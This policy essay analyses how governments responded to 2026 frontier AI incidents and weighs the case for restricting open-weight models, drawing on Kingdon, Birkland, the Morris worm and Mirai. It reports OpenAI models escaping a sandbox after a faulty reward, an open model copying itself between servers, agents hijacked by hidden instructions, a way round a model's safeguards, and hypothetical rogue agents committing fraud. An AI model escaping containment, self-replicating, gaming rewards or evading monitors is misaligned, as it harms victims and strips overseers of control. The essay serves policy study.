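John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain how governments choose a response after a shock. It draws on 247 interviews with people in and around US federal health and transport policy, and describes three streams that run largely separately: the problems people are worried about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as who won the last election. A policy window opens when the three come together. It usually closes soon, so there is seldom time to develop a new idea. This favors people who already have a proposal and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

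Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the shocks themselves, which he called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, and affects an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the accident. Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, because an organised community of earthquake scientists and engineers was ready to propose it.

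OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 fits Birkland's definition well. An agent spreading slowly through television boxes would fit it badly, because it would be neither sudden nor obvious, and specialists might know about it months before anyone else.

Kingdon's theory also implies that people will fight over what the problem is, because the definition determines which proposals are relevant. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected in July to calling OpenAI's models rogue. She argued that talk of lost control obscured a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do, and that few people understood the limits of sandboxes. If she is right, the remedy is better test design. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute concluded from the same facts that the government needs to see what AI companies are building before they release it.

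This qualifies Alexander's advice. Forcing a vote before a disaster may well waste political capital, but writing the bill beforehand uses little of it and determines what legislation is ready afterwards. He would leave that work to "the usual government and civil society actors", so his plan depends on them having done it.

### The Morris worm and Mirai

Two earlier attacks show how much responses to a small computer disaster can vary. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether each computer was already infected, but one time in seven it copied itself even if the answer was yes, in case an administrator had faked that answer. This rate was far too high, and computers accumulated so many copies that they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm reached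 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. The US General Accounting Office reported damage estimates from $100,000 to $10 million.

Within a week of the incident, specialists met near Baltimore to discuss what had gone wrong, and they recommended a permanent centre to coordinate responses to such emergencies. Before the end of the year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports of attacks, warn others and help with repairs. A court convicted Morris in 1990 under a computer crime law that had been in place since 1986, before the incident.

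CERT was useful by the criterion here, since a coordination centre can deal with worse attacks than the one that led to its creation. However, it could advise software companies but not make them sell safer products. Incidents reported to it rose from 132 in 1989 to 137,529 in 2003, largely because the internet had grown.

Mirai did more damage and led to slower action. The botnet infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices at its peak in late 2016, mostly by trying some 60 common factory passwords. One of its makers published the source code on 30 September. On 21 October a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. The three young men who built Mirai pleaded guilty in December 2017, but by then other people were running their own versions of the code. The main laws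 on device security came much later.

| Law | In force | Time after the Dyn attack | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 327 | January 2020 | 3 years 2 months | "Reasonable" security for connected devices, such as a unique password |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act | December 2020 | 4 years 1 month | Devices that federal agencies buy |
| UK product security law | April 2024 | 7 years 6 months | Default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated period of updates |
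| EU Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 (main duties) | 11 years 2 months | Most products with digital parts |

The early laws are narrow, and the broad law is the slowest. Meanwhile, Kimwolf, a botnet of television boxes, grew to more than three times the size of Mirai.

DARPA could act quickly in 1988 because it needed no new law. It had paid for much of the network and already funded the institute at Carnegie Mellon that became CERT's home, and the victims were the researchers who could design a remedy. When Mirai spread in 2016, the remedy depended on manufacturers in many countries, who had lost nothing. Most owners of infected cameras hadn't noticed the infection, since the cameras still worked. An ownerless agent running on an open model would probably be more like Mirai in this respect. Publishing Mirai's code also resembles publishing a model's weights, because in both cases catching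 the original maker doesn't stop others from using what was released.

The time a response takes also weakens the argument for waiting. If a response takes R years, the first incident has to come within the first T − R years to be of any use, and the chance of that is 1 − e^(−λ(T − R)). With a gap of three years, a response as quick as CERT would barely change the earlier results. If the response takes 17 months, as the Oil Pollution Act did, the chance falls from 95 to 80 per cent when incidents come once a year on average, and from 45 to 27 per cent when they come once every five years. A law as slow as California's on devices would take effect after the three years were over, even if the incident came on the first day.

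### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

The closest evidence of how governments would respond is their response to the frontier incidents of July to September 2026. Most of the entries in the table below come from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and its October and November editions. The entries on the Senate inquiry, the channel with China and the origin of the investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, come from three Axios reports published in September. The last column is a judgement based on dates and on what the people involved said.

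| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind anyone? | Does it address loss of control? | Did the incidents cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | No, in committee | Yes, but not in tests | Yes, at least its timing |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | No, in committee | Yes, as one catastrophic risk | Under way since June |
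| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI evaluators and auditors | Yes | Indirectly | Under way since 2025 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the breach | It imposes no new rule | Yes | Yes |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to let outside evaluators work inside them | No | Yes | In part |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | No, in committee | Yes | In part |
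| 25 September | US announces a channel with China for AI incidents | No | Possibly | Unclear |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes | Yes, mainly newer ones |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with President Trump | No | In part | In part |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to assess AI | No | Possibly, report due in 120 days | In part |
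| 15 October | Press reports FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, to hand over documents | As consumer protection | Inquiry already under way, then widened |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| 16 October | Politico reveals Anthropic's draft bill | No | Yes, above a high threshold | Under way since June |
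| November | House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No | In part | In part |

Only California's laws and the FTC's subpoenas are binding, and both had begun before OpenAI's admission. The measures that the incidents clearly prompted are all either voluntary or waiting for a vote.

The ten voluntary practices include some sensible advice, such as limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems where agents can't reach them. These precautions would have helped in July and would matter even more with stronger models, but a company may ignore them. Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that the accord is 308 words long and quotes David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, calling it "no substitute for hard law". Voluntary restraint can even bring legal trouble. After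 Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down and others agreed, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

It is too early to conclude that the warning failed. Four and a half months passed between OpenAI's admission and 4 December, and the Oil Pollution Act took almost four times as long. The timing was also poor, because most members of Congress left Washington in mid-September to campaign. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that laboratories could slow themselves down if they wanted to (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

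The elections may matter more than the incidents did. Democrats, who mostly favour regulation, won both chambers and take over in January 2027. Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, will be a leader of the new House majority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of that concern was surely about electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Trump can still veto a bill. Legislators also had not agreed on what to include, or on whether federal law should override the states, as the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that wants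 compulsory audits, was still more hopeful than a year earlier, because the public was paying attention and states were passing laws.

Another way to use the window is to appoint a commission. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for building agreement quickly. That commission published its report 34 months after the attacks. At the same pace, counting from July 2026, an AI commission would report in 2029. Baird wants some steps taken immediately, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, which would reduce the harm from waiting for the rest.

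### The proposals that were ready

The record fits Kingdon's theory closely. On 4 June, five weeks before the attack, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a broad AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of such proposals. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Trump had already ordered a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as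 the Associated Press noted in July. The suspension power goes further, because a review before release may never cover a research model that stays inside the company.

Anthropic also had a proposal ready. Under its draft bill, which Lau and colleagues summarise, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause losses of $1 billion, and it would have to result from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that no other federal agency could order a laboratory to stop releasing a model. The company said it had been advocating these ideas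 since June.

AI safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's law on frontier models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The company has an obvious interest in how strict the rules are, though it could reasonably say that a threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders. A policy window helps whoever already has a bill drafted, and some of those drafts would leave the rules looser than before.

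The FRONTIER Act has moved in the other direction. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws stricter than the federal ones, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Five months of incidents or the election may have made her more ambitious, and the dates fit both explanations.

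### Rules that would have missed the attack

California already had a law for reporting serious AI incidents when Hugging Face was attacked. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not apply to the attack because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Even when the law requires a report, the report goes to the state and not to the public.

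Lieu and his Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack, but it has a similar gap. It would require the biggest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised the definition as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once the agents reached Hugging Face, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. It would still be hard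 to apply the bill to the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

Such exclusions exist because testers try to make models misbehave, and they couldn't work if they had to file a report each time they succeeded. A better rule would exempt whatever stays inside the test and cover anything that reaches someone else's system. It is discouraging that a bill inspired by one of the best-documented AI incidents so far uses a different rule, but Congress could still correct it because the bill hasn't left committee.

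### An incident with no company to summon

Nearly every response in the table depended on there being a company involved. OpenAI could pause its training because it controlled the models, and the FTC could send subpoenas because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, records and lawyers. If an ownerless agent were running on a downloaded model, the FTC would have nobody to subpoena, and nobody could agree to a pause.

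The draft laws would have the same difficulty. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The developer of a free model might never earn that much from it, and couldn't shut down other people's copies if it did. Crowell & Moring list two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that hack, but a victim would first have to find the operator. The bill to ban superintelligence is broader. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would also punish individuals and create a department able to order dangerous systems off the internet, though somebody would still have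 to carry out the order. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal off switch is "near impossible to implement today", and compared the idea to shutting down the internet globally.

This would weaken the response, but it would also remove the main excuse for not acting. Johnson responded to the July incidents by saying that the laboratories could restrain themselves, and the accord relies on the same self-restraint. Neither approach works when no laboratory is involved. Officials also couldn't blame an ownerless incident on one company's carelessness, as they could with OpenAI's sandbox, so they might be more willing to accept that the problem is general.

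If nobody could tell who had released the agent, lawmakers would have to rely on measures that work without that knowledge. CERT is a good example, because its staff could warn and help victims without knowing who had released a worm. Congress could pay for a similar centre for rogue agents, require internet providers to quarantine infected customers, and require large victims such as hospitals to report attacks and keep the evidence. The new House caucus plans to do part of this. It intends to respond rapidly to AI incidents, work out their causes and inform Congress, though it has no legal powers of its own.

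Such measures would help against one kind of danger, because a country that can find and quarantine a weak agent on thousands of machines is better prepared for a stronger one that escapes from a laboratory. But they would not change how frontier companies train, test and monitor their models, which is where the July incidents began. Hardly anyone in Congress has drafted such measures for ownerless agents, so if an incident happened soon, officials would look for simple, available measures aimed at someone they could identify. The obvious targets would be the developers who publish open weights and the sites that host them.

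## What restricting open-weight models would and would not fix

If an ownerless agent ran on a downloaded model, officials would probably restrict open-weight models, and Alexander expects an outright ban. Nobody can recall published weights, so restrictions would mostly help by covering models that developers have not yet published.

If every developer stopped publishing weights today, the best open model would stay about as capable as it is now, so a hospital with unpatched servers would be in as much danger as before. But closed models would keep improving, and within a year the open models' lag would grow from 4–7 months to 16–19 months. If the length of task closed models can handle keeps doubling every four months, the best closed model could then handle tasks 16 to 27 times as long as the best open one could, compared with 2 to 3.4 times now. Anyone defending a network with a closed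 model would have a far bigger advantage over an agent running on an open one.

A partial stop would achieve much less. A criminal or a careless user can pick any open model, so what matters is how far the best one trails the frontier. If the leading open developer trails by five months and the runner-up by eight, stopping the leader adds only three months to the lag. Stopping only American developers would currently add nothing, because the strongest open models are Chinese. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

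Restrictions on open-weight models would not cover closed frontier models, which caused the incidents of July 2026. This is the main reason for calling the restrictions misdirected. But open models reach the level of today's closed ones within months, so a rule that stopped developers from publishing a dangerous next generation would lower the risk from more capable open models.

### What each measure would reach

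Governments have at least five ways to restrict open models. The table shows what each could do if one government adopted it alone.

| Measure | Copies already downloaded | Future releases | Foreign developers | Closed frontier systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests before release | No effect | Could delay or stop a dangerous one | Little effect unless their own government also requires tests | Same tests could apply |
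| Ban on hosting or commercial use | Keep working, though law-abiding companies stop using them | Fewer users and less income for the developer | Lose customers in that country | No effect |
| Government procurement list | Public offices and perhaps their contractors stop using them | No direct effect | Lose government customers | No effect unless listed |
| Sanctions | No effect on how they run | Developer may have less money and fewer chips | The usual target | No effect on domestic companies |
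| Export controls | No effect | Could stop domestic developers from publishing | Reachable mainly through chips | Can cut off foreign customers within hours |

None of these measures would switch off an agent that was already running. To do that, a government would need the quarantines and clean-up campaigns that worked against Mirai.

### Testing models before release

Testing is the only one of the five that would judge a model by how dangerous it is. A useful test has to imitate what users will do with the weights, so evaluators would remove the safeguards, connect the model to good hacking tools and let it work for a long time. They would also need a margin for improvements they can't imitate, such as further training by others. Suppose regulators consider a model too dangerous to publish once it can do hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours, and later improvements could triple the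 length of task it can handle. They should then reject any model that, when tested, can do tasks that take an expert more than about three hours and twenty minutes. A margin that wide would also block some models that would never have become dangerous.

A developer could instead offer the model only through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. If agents built on it misbehaved in that time, the developer could still switch them off, as OpenAI did in July. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by less than three weeks, which was too short to learn much this way.

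The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, favours a similar, graded approach. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the choice between "open" and "closed" and propose that developers release a model more openly the stronger the evidence that it is safe. They accept that users can get round built-in safeguards by retraining the model, so in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they also ask for common standards and for society to prepare for dangerous open models. Graded release leaves more room to correct mistakes than a choice between open and closed, because a developer can widen access to a hosted model and narrow it again, but the last step, publishing the weights, is still irreversible.

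In the United States, a developer might challenge compulsory testing under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. Legal scholars disagree about whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concluded that the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because of what they are made from, but concedes that the point is contestable.

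In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it held that the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must promptly review the decision. A safety test with a 30-day limit could meet those conditions. A compulsory wait of several months would be harder to defend, although evaluators would learn more from it.

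A testing requirement would do little to restrict foreign developers. An American law could require Z.ai to pass a test before selling to American customers, but it couldn't stop the company from posting a model's weights on a server in another country.

### Banning hosts and refusing to buy

Some companies that host open models offer the files for download, while others run the models on their own computers and sell access. A ban would affect each kind of company differently.

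Removing the files from popular sites would inconvenience casual users, some of whom run agents carelessly. People who already had copies could still share them. Small models are easy to share, but GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and needs expensive hardware, so most people who use it at full size have to rent it from a company. That company can see unusual activity and cut a customer off. Banning the service would remove one of the few places where an open model has an operator, and some customers would move to private machines that nobody monitors. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a related free-market argument that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with abuse. Requiring these companies to monitor agents and report the ones that go wrong would therefore do more good here than a ban.

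Some people in Washington still want penalties, and according to an essay in Lawfare, the proposals include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts would have a reason to watch for attacks by agents if they were liable only for ignoring signs of one. But a host that was liable simply for offering a Chinese model would drop the model and learn nothing about the agents using it.

A procurement list is narrower, since it controls only what the government and perhaps its contractors use. In 2025 Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, proposed barring federal contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on government work. There are good security reasons for such limits. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, and a hijacked agent inside a ministry could do a lot of damage. Manhattan Institute's *An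 American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American models.

In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. So the weakness came from how DeepSeek built its models, not from publishing the weights. A list based on test results would exclude any easily hijacked model, including an American one that a list of Chinese companies would miss. Neither list would affect an agent run by a hobbyist.

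### Sanctions and export controls

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies are "on the table". In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration would almost certainly add some of these companies to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to any organisation on that list. Z.ai, which has been listed since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, though the listing may have slowed its progress.

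Sanctions could also make an investigation harder. After an incident involving a Chinese open model, American investigators would want the developer's help in recognising the model and understanding how it behaves. A developer under heavier sanctions would have less reason to help. It would also have less reason to warn organisations about weaknesses in their systems, as Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.3, and the Chinese government might not let it.

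Export controls are much more effective against closed models than open-weight ones. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how US officials learned of a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that might help hackers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. The department could not have forced a similar shutdown of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which was released in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use and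 alter it.

Khawam (2026) concludes in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a product must pass through and that somebody can block. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, holds that export controls function only where such chokepoints are physical. A public file has no such chokepoint, so controls have to apply before publication. The government where a developer works can forbid it to publish the weights, and the countries that make advanced chips can limit who trains models on them.

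On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls by posting a rule that bars Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule could slow the training of large Chinese models, both open and closed. But an essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Chip controls also have little effect on an agent that can run on one older chip, as Qwen3.6-27B can.

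### China's draft controls

China can stop the leading open-weight developers from publishing, which no American agency can do. On 16 October 2026, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Their joint notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would ban the export of some and require a licence for the others.

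Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the proposed bans AI tools that generate and disguise malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools for finding software flaws. They would also need one for the weights, source code and design of a large model if it meets any one of three conditions:

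- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) worked out which models these conditions would cover. It found no released Chinese model above the first threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, were above the second. The third condition is the broadest because a high ranking on a single measure could be enough to meet it, and the measures include overall performance, training efficiency and the number of requests a model receives.

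These conditions fit the danger of a rogue agent poorly. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from server to server in May, would need about 74 times as many parameters to reach the second threshold. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, is also well below it. Either model could need a licence if it ranked high enough on some measure, but a ranking shows only relative capability. A model that needed a licence this year could drop out of the top ten next year and no longer need one, while remaining just as able to break into a hospital's computers. Safety is also one of the measures, so a model could need a licence for ranking among the safest in the world.

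The draft would also do little to stop publication. It exempts technology that is already public, so copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could keep circulating. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that developers who publish their AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which would be approved more or less on filing. Companies could sell access over the internet without a licence. They would need one to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but could get automatic approval if they used their own overseas cloud.

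Read literally, the draft would let Moonshot publish a successor to Kimi K3 after filling in a form. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), said it was unclear what the fast approval would mean in practice. He expected the paperwork to delay or prevent some deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that Beijing could narrow or withdraw automatic approval later. If a serious incident involved a Chinese open model, the government would already have a legal means of stopping the next release within days, instead of having to create one in a hurry.

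The public could comment until 15 November. Soon afterwards, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, noted that the consultation had ended but still called the measures proposals. News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no final version. However, one part of the measures has applied since 16 October, requiring Chinese companies to register any export of the listed technologies beforehand until the revised list takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of such a requirement arriving with a draft, and suggests that the government wants better information before deciding what to license.

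ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. A long wait between draft and law gives them more time to do so. A government that responded to an incident by announcing a future ban would create the same incentive, and developers might release models with less testing than usual.

### Restraint by Chinese developers

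Some Chinese companies have already held back their models' offensive hacking ability, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent Chinese models have also become better at defence. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on attacks from the training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect.

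Keeping a dangerous skill out of a model is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge as well as change the model's behavior. It also helps against accidents, because an agent that is bad at hacking does less damage even when nobody told it to attack.

An agent can make up for gaps in its training by reading public information about new security flaws, as the experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues did. Defence and attack also overlap, since a model has to understand a flaw to repair it. Anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can still download GLM-5.3.

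Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model does more to prevent an ownerless incident than removing a skill does, because Alibaba can cut off a customer whose agent misbehaves. But the company also earns money by selling access, so safety may not have been its main reason. The decision may not last, since Alibaba could publish the next version's weights if that suited its business.

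Both forms of restraint came quickly. The draft controls appeared in mid-October, and the changed models were out by late November, before any final rule. The companies may have been responding to the draft, to CrowdStrike's report that hackers had used a DeepSeek model, or to other pressure from officials. China's top economic planning body said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. Whatever the reason, a few large companies under government influence can change course faster than a legislature can pass a law. It is unclear how many smaller developers would follow.

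### Safety, trade and rivalry

Most of the American pressure on Chinese open models began as a dispute about copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Manhattan Institute reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the restrictions that some officials floated were retaliation for this alleged copying. Uren described the expected additions to the Entity List as a way to protect investment in American AI.

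Copying probably makes open models more dangerous by shortening the capability lag. But a company that copies may keep its model private, and an open model can be dangerous even if its developer copied nothing. For example, an agent running on Kimi K3 would be no safer if Moonshot had proved that all its training data was its own.

China's motives are also mixed. The ministry's spokesperson said that malicious-code tools could harm everyone's security if non-state groups obtained them and that AI must remain under human control, and offered talks with other countries on AI that spreads or escapes control. But the same notice also covers technologies that can't go rogue, including chip design, large computing clusters and the manufacture of solar cells. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company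 TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset.

The dates are also evidence that the draft was not a response to rogue AI. Uren wrote on 24 July that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on open models. That was only three days after OpenAI's admission, so the idea probably predated the admission. The later incidents may have influenced the wording on human control, but there is no direct evidence of that.

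A restriction adopted for commercial reasons can still lower risk. If the draft leads Alibaba to keep its strongest model on its own computers, nobody can run an ownerless agent on that model. But the motive affects how long the restriction will last. A government that limits exports to gain leverage may relax the limits in return for a trade concession, when the models are more dangerous than before.

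### What defenders would lose

Restrictions also affect people who use open models for defence. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 in July after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its analysis. The company could have kept its copy under a halt to new releases, but after a year without new open models, a victim in the same position would be using a year-old model against agents built on the latest closed ones. Although the halt would help defenders against an agent running on an open model, it would hurt some of them against one that had escaped from a frontier laboratory.

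Laboratories could reduce this cost by giving verified defenders access to closed models with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That wouldn't help an organisation that can't send its data outside. It would also leave defenders dependent on a service that a government can interrupt. A security team outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for almost three weeks in June. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes up the same concern about national independence in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

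Nvidia cites defence as one reason to support open models. Shivam reports that Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July with Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and others. The alliance argues that security teams need AI they can inspect, alter and run themselves. Nvidia gains from the spread of open models because it sells the chips that run them, but the Hugging Face case supports the alliance's argument.

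### Who wants what

The industry letter of July 2026 warned the United States against broad restrictions on open models. According to the Lawfare essay on hosting liability, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations backed it. Tech Policy Press agrees with the signatories that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says their campaign "overshot its mark". It sees no reason to exempt open models from rules on foreseeable risks, since closed models pose those risks too. That position is better than the ones the letter's critics and strongest supporters usually take, because a rule about risk can apply to both kinds of model.

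Truth on the Market supports a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and would drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. The Manhattan Institute would go further and encourage more American releases. Under its proposal, laboratories that want an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give companies a reason to accept testing without a general licensing law. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models in time for release, so they would need to be free to fail them.

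Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from limits on open rivals. In a July 2025 interview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the question of open or closed models a "red herring" and said he judged a competitor's model by how good it was. He was talking about competition, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill Anthropic had drafted by October 2026 deals with frontier models, so it might not cover a trailing open model.

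### When a restriction would lower the risk

Whether restricting open-weight models would help depends on the details of the incident. In one hypothetical case, somebody tells an agent running on a small, year-old model to earn enough to cover its own costs, then forgets about it, and the agent turns to fraud to pay for rented chips. Stopping new releases would not help, because thousands of people already have the model. Officials would do better to require companies that rent out chips to know their customers and act on complaints.

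In the second case, a developer releases a large open model, and within a month many users' agents start breaking into other companies' systems. The developer has a stronger version almost ready. Halting that release would be appropriate. Ordering hosts to suspend the current model would also cover many of the running copies, because few people own the hardware to run a model of that size.

A restriction on open models is likely to lower the risk of rogue incidents if it meets most of these conditions:

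- It applies before publication.
- It depends on what the model can do after evaluators have removed its safeguards, with a margin for later improvement.
- It covers every developer close to the open frontier, which at present requires China's cooperation.
- Closed models face the same tests, including those that a laboratory uses only internally.
- Defenders keep access to models they can run on their own machines.

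No measure in force or formally proposed meets all five. The Chinese draft comes closest to meeting the third because it would bind the leading open developers, but it would also approve their releases automatically.

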